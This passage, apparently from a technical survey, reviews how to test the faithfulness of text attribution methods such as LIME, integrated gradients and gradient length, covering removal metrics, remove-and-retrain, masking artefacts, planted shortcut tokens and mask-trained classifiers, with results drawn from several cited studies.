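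The researchers say these results align with the automated tests, but the comparison with PartitionSHAP does not. On the same model and dataset, PartitionSHAP had scored 9.4 and C-LIME 13.6, yet participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. People's impressions are therefore a poor way to choose the more accurate method, even when they work with language models. Neither study tested whether a heatmap helped readers predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

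Larger units give readers less to take in, but they hide details. In one news summary, MExGen's phrase-level scores suggested that the model had closely paraphrased "further skeletal remains" but had generalised "M54" to "motorway". A single score for the whole sentence could not have separated the two. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *TokenShapley* that sentence-level attribution is inadequate for tracing a particular number, year or name in an answer.

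MExGen's mixture of sentences and phrases is a sensible compromise, but the practitioners did not clearly prefer it to sentences alone. They chose the mixture 56.2% of the time, which was not a statistically significant majority.

PromptExp instead scores larger units by adding up the scores of their tokens. This favours long passages. For example, a 20-token instruction whose tokens score 0.02 each gets 0.40, more than a decisive word that scores 0.30. The sum can also be far too low when words overlap in meaning, as "doctor" and "patient" do. Removing the whole passage and measuring the change avoids both errors and takes only one extra run per passage.

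## Testing whether text attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. People's impressions are a poor guide to this, and nobody knows the correct attribution for a real classifier. Most tests therefore remove the words that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Like the attribution methods themselves, these tests have to replace the missing words with something.

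### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two measures that Enguehard and others used to compare baselines and paths. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for text x, and let r be the words that an attribution ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

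Here x∖r is the text without those words, and m(r) is the probability when only those words remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores are better, since a low sufficiency score means that those words alone almost preserve the prediction.

The earlier sentence "not very good" had a sentiment score of −1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.731 for the negative label. The table gives both measures for each word that an attribution might rank first, with [MASK] in place of missing words.

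| Top word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.047 | 0.684 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| "very" | 0.881 | −0.150 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| "good" | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.119 | 0.612 |

Comprehensiveness is clearly higher for "not" than for "very". Its value for "very" is negative because removing that word leaves "not good", which is more negative than "not very good". Sufficiency can't distinguish the two words, since neither affects this model unless "good" is present.

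On longer texts, the result depends on how many words the test removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also combined the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They compared attention, the plain gradient and LIME on seven datasets, with random rankings as a reference. LIME, which removes words at random, did best on both measures on six of them. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the relevant words, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.180 for the gradient, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random rankings.

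On film reviews, attention matched the words people highlighted better than LIME did, but scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 compared with 0.187). *ICE* (2026) similarly reports that, for three language models on e-SNLI, agreement with human highlights had almost no correlation with performance on removal tests.

Both measures also treat all the selected words alike, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out. If the top two words have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is the same as if both had 0.5. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that the measures can also miss bias. In classifiers that had failed to learn their task, the plain gradient was strongly biased, but its scores of 0.00 on both measures did not distinguish it from other methods. If a model hardly responds to any word, removing words barely changes its output,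 however bad the ranking is.

### When the test and the method share a blank

Pham and colleagues compared deleting words with replacing them with plausible alternatives, and showed that a removal test can favour methods that remove words in the same way as the test. Suppose a classifier gives "a gripping finale" a positive probability of 0.90, and that the probability changes as follows when one word is missing.

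| Missing word | Replaced with [MASK] | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "gripping" | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "finale" | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A method that masks one word at a time ranks "gripping" first, and a method that deletes one word at a time ranks "finale" first. If the test replaces words with [MASK], the first method has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and the second 0.20. If the test deletes words, the scores are 0.15 and 0.35. Each method scores higher when the test removes words the same way the method does, so neither result shows which attribution is better.

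When the test removes a single word, comprehensiveness equals the score that masking or deleting that word produces, so no other method can do better with the same blank. This advantage weakens when the test removes many words together, because words interact. But it probably helps to explain LIME's lead in ERASER, where both the method and the test remove words.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing should in theory do best on tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. The paper instead counts how often the predicted label flips. Counting flips weakens the advantage but may not remove it, since a larger fall in probability also makes a flip more likely.

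Another option is to average over several blanks. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) does this with deletion, [MASK] and attention masking, which stops the model from using a token without removing it from the text. An average depends less on any one blank, but it can hide differences between them. A method that does very well with deletion and badly with [MASK] may get the same average as one that is mediocre with both.

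### Removing and retraining

Removal tests also share the problem of unfamiliar input, since a large change in output may come from the gaps themselves.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the input with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input.

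Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is the kind of test that Pham and colleagues later ran on film reviews. On images, it works as follows:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
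4. Repeat the training five times and compare the average with the result for randomly chosen pixels.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combined many noisy gradient estimates, one by squaring them and the other by taking their variance, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 measurements, only four of which carried information. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless measurements as most important and removed measurements in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

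However, retraining means testing a new model instead of the original. Suppose that many reviews contain both "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier relies only on "superb". A faithful attribution ranks "superb" first. If "superb" is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" instead, so accuracy hardly changes and the attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information causes this problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant information is removed.

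They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because ROAR measures how much useful information a ranking removes from the data, and the original model may have ignored some of it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that repeated training requires a lot of computation and can leak the correct label. If the choice of which inputs to remove depends on the label, a new classifier may be able to predict the label from the pattern of removed inputs.

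### The influence of chance on a blank

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) rejected part of Hooker and colleagues' reasoning in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that when a researcher replaces some words and a given trained model's output changes, the replacement is clearly the cause, and that a model that had learned to handle such replacements would be a different model.

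Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends largely on accidents of training. In their example, a BERT model is trained to classify single words by sentiment. It never sees [MASK] during this training, yet every attribution compares a word with [MASK]. Suppose that two training runs both give "good" a positive probability of 0.9, but one gives [MASK] 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. The attribution for "good" is then 0.7 in one run and 0.1 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word. Each figure correctly describes how that model's output changes, but people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from its data, not the effect of its random starting values.

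Hase and colleagues measured how much different ways of blanking out tokens reduce a model's accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST2, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Since every method removed the same tokens, they took differences in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar each kind of blank was to the model. [MASK] and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. On SST2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with [MASK]. For RoBERTa, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking.

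Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best blank. This is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity than the other results, because a plausible replacement can turn "great" into "bad", and a classifier should then change its prediction.

To get the model used to gaps, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to every training batch, with 5% to 50% of its tokens left. Average accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on text with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between types of blank almost disappeared.

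This training also changed how attribution methods compared with one another. The table shows their sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Taylor search uses a HotFlip-style estimate to choose which words to keep, gradient search fits a mask by gradient descent, and Anchors looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with gaps |
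|---|---|---|
| Taylor search | 6.91 | 28.00 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 33.98 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

With the new training, LIME moves from fourth place to first, although its lead over Taylor search is within the margin of error, and integrated gradients moves from last to fourth. A ranking based on ordinary classifiers may therefore partly reflect how well each method exploits those classifiers' odd responses to gaps. Trying random selections of words and keeping the best gave −1.54 with ordinary training and 15.38 with the new training. The negative score means that the fragments it found made the model slightly more confident than the full text did.

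### Planted shortcuts

One way to test faithfulness without removing words is to train a model whose important words are known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted into the training data artificial tokens that determined the label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens highest.

The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token such as "#0" or "#1" determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both tokens are present and their order determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model would learn to respond only to the combination.

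They applied each shortcut to SST2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, making nine combinations. On texts where only the shortcut indicated the label, models trained with the shortcuts scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. This is strong evidence that the models trained with the shortcuts used the planted tokens and that nothing else in those texts could have indicated the label.

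The main measure was precision, the share of the one or two highest-ranked tokens that were planted. Bastings and colleagues compared eight settings of integrated gradients, varying the output (logit or probability), the baseline (zero vector or [MASK]) and the number of points on the path (100 or 1,000). The table shows the average precision for BERT over the nine combinations.

| Output | Baseline | 100 points | 1,000 points |
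|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Zero vector | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Logit | [MASK] | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Probability | Zero vector | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Probability | [MASK] | 0.43 | 0.46 |

With logits, [MASK] beat the zero vector in seven combinations and tied in two. The largest gain, from 0.29 to 0.71, was for the single-token shortcut in SST2. With probabilities, the choice of baseline made almost no difference on average, so the choice between logits and probabilities can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Bastings and colleagues also tried padding, which averaged only 0.36 with logits. This supports Enguehard's preference for [MASK] over padding, and here a match between the blank and the test cannot explain the result.

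The zero baseline gave the same precision, to two decimal places, as input × gradient in all nine combinations. Following a path from zero therefore brought no benefit for BERT. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences are unreliable.

The next table compares methods on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. Integrated gradients uses logits and 100 points, and the LSTM uses its unknown-word token instead of [MASK]. Gradient length is the length of each token's gradient vector, so it does not show whether the token supports or opposes the label.

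| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] or unknown word | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Input × gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM, and the better baseline for BERT is slightly worse for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its result to its input. In IMDB reviews with an ordered pair of planted tokens, a reader would have to go through an average of two tokens ranked by gradient length to find both, compared with 82 for integrated gradients with [MASK].

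LIME also worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token (average 0.83) than when it replaced them with [MASK] (0.78) or deleted them (0.76). The researchers attribute this to the classifier's final training, which included the unknown-word token but not [MASK]. This fits the argument for familiar blanks.

The planted tokens are unusually simple evidence, and this is their main limitation. Each was new to the vocabulary, and one or two of them determined the label. A method that finds "#0" may still be poor at dividing credit among the many ordinary words that make a review positive.

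### Classifiers that accept gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar keep the removal test but change the model. Their approach is similar to that of Hase and colleagues but covers a wider range of masking rates. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they choose a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and replace that share of its tokens with [MASK]. People would use this same classifier in practice, so the test needs no second model.

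They applied this to RoBERTa in two sizes on 16 datasets:

- Inference between sentences: RTE, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and CB.
- Paraphrase: MRPC and QQP.
- Sentiment: SST2 and IMDB.
- Diagnosis from medical records: Anemia and Diabetes.
- Grammatical acceptability: CoLA.
- Question answering: BoolQ and three bAbI tasks.

The researchers report that performance on unmasked text did not drop, and that it improved slightly on some tasks. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on two of the bAbI tasks.

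When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label, while classifiers given the new training did about as well as guessing. Masked text was also consistently familiar only after the new training, according to a statistical comparison of the models' internal activations. The researchers point out that such a comparison can detect unfamiliar input but cannot prove that input is familiar.

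Madsen, Reddy and Chandar test an attribution by masking the highest-ranked tokens, recalculating the attribution on the remaining tokens, and repeating until none are left. Recalculating accounts for information that is repeated across tokens. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A higher score is better, and a negative score means the attribution is worse than random.

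| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient | −3.7 | 19.7 |

The training teaches the classifier to handle [MASK], but the test is still circular because the first two methods use the same [MASK] as the test, and beam search directly optimises the test's result. Integrated gradients starts from the zero vector, which the classifier was not trained to handle. The researchers did not try it with [MASK] as the baseline, so its worse result on SST2 may be partly due to the mismatched baseline. It still matched one-at-a-time masking on bAbI-2.

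Whether a method uses signs also explains part of the differences. Removing words according to a signed ranking can take the positive words out of a positive review and leave the negative ones, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. Gradient length does not distinguish positive words from negative ones. Among the methods that ignore signs, integrated gradients and gradient length perform almost equally.

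The approach cannot test an already deployed classifier, and it relies on a masked language model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest training next-word models to use a mask token, or stating in a chatbot's prompt that some text is redacted, but they did not test either idea.

### Tests on large language models

Recent tests on large models use different blanks to replace tokens. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, replaces the tokens of a question with padding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* holds that a masking test is valid only if the model has been trained to treat the replacement as a blank, and ordinary next-word training does not do this for whitespace or padding.

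*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) removes a token by stopping every position from attending to it, which leaves the prompt intact. Deleting the token would shift the positions of later tokens and could change how the tokenizer splits the text. Hase and colleagues found that attention masking was one of the two least disruptive ways to blank out a token in BERT and RoBERTa, but they did not test next-word models.

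Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, instead use a generator to rewrite the important words so that the text stays fluent and the test needs no blank. But the new words can add information, as "warm" did when it replaced "forced" in the negative film review.

*ICE* compared deletion with a second way of removing words on seven models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. It measured faithfulness as a win rate, where 50% is chance. Deletion gave higher estimates than the other method on the short texts of SST2, but lower estimates for most models on IMDB's long reviews. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same attributions depending on how they remove words.

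With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and method fell below 50%. Most of these used gradients, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence rather than to the content relevant to the task. These results suggest that an attribution method that works on BERT may not work on a chatbot.

Results also depend on whether the test removes tokens or restores them. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, attributions beat random rankings for 91% of targets when tokens were removed in order of importance, but for only 78% when the test began with the tokens removed and then restored them. The paper also found that judging the attributions by completeness would have rejected rankings that passed these tests.

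*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models with four measures, but it uses only seven prompts. That is too few to rank the methods, because a few unusual prompts could change the order.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models even with a better blank, because these models can answer from memory. If a document says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a model will probably still answer "Paris" without that sentence. The low comprehensiveness shows that the model didn't need the sentence, but not whether it used the sentence when it was present. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the document would be more informative, because the answer would show whether the model relied on the text or its memory. The paper also warns that unnatural text can trigger a refusal, which researchers could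 mistake for the effect of losing important information.

### Why rankings of methods disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between widely used attribution methods was below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. Before treating two methods as competing explanations, a researcher should check that these choices match and then measure each method's numerical error.

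The plain gradient's results on BERT can depend heavily on how a study turns each token's gradient into a single score. Hase and colleagues found that the plain gradient did much worse than other methods on SST2, while Bastings and colleagues found it almost perfect on the same dataset. Hase and colleagues added up the entries of each token's gradient, so positive and negative entries could cancel out, whereas Bastings and colleagues got their high scores from the gradient's length. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries instead, which ranks tokens the same way as adding them up, precision on SST2 fell to between 0.41 and 0.45. The two studies therefore largely agree about the version they both tested.

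The results for input × gradient are harder to reconcile. It did worse than random on SST2 in Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's test, but often beat integrated gradients in Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama and Gemma. Those experiments used next-word models and replaced tokens with zero vectors, whereas Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used RoBERTa and replaced tokens with a trained [MASK]. Running input × gradient and integrated gradients on the same model with each replacement would show how much of the difference comes from the way the test replaces tokens.
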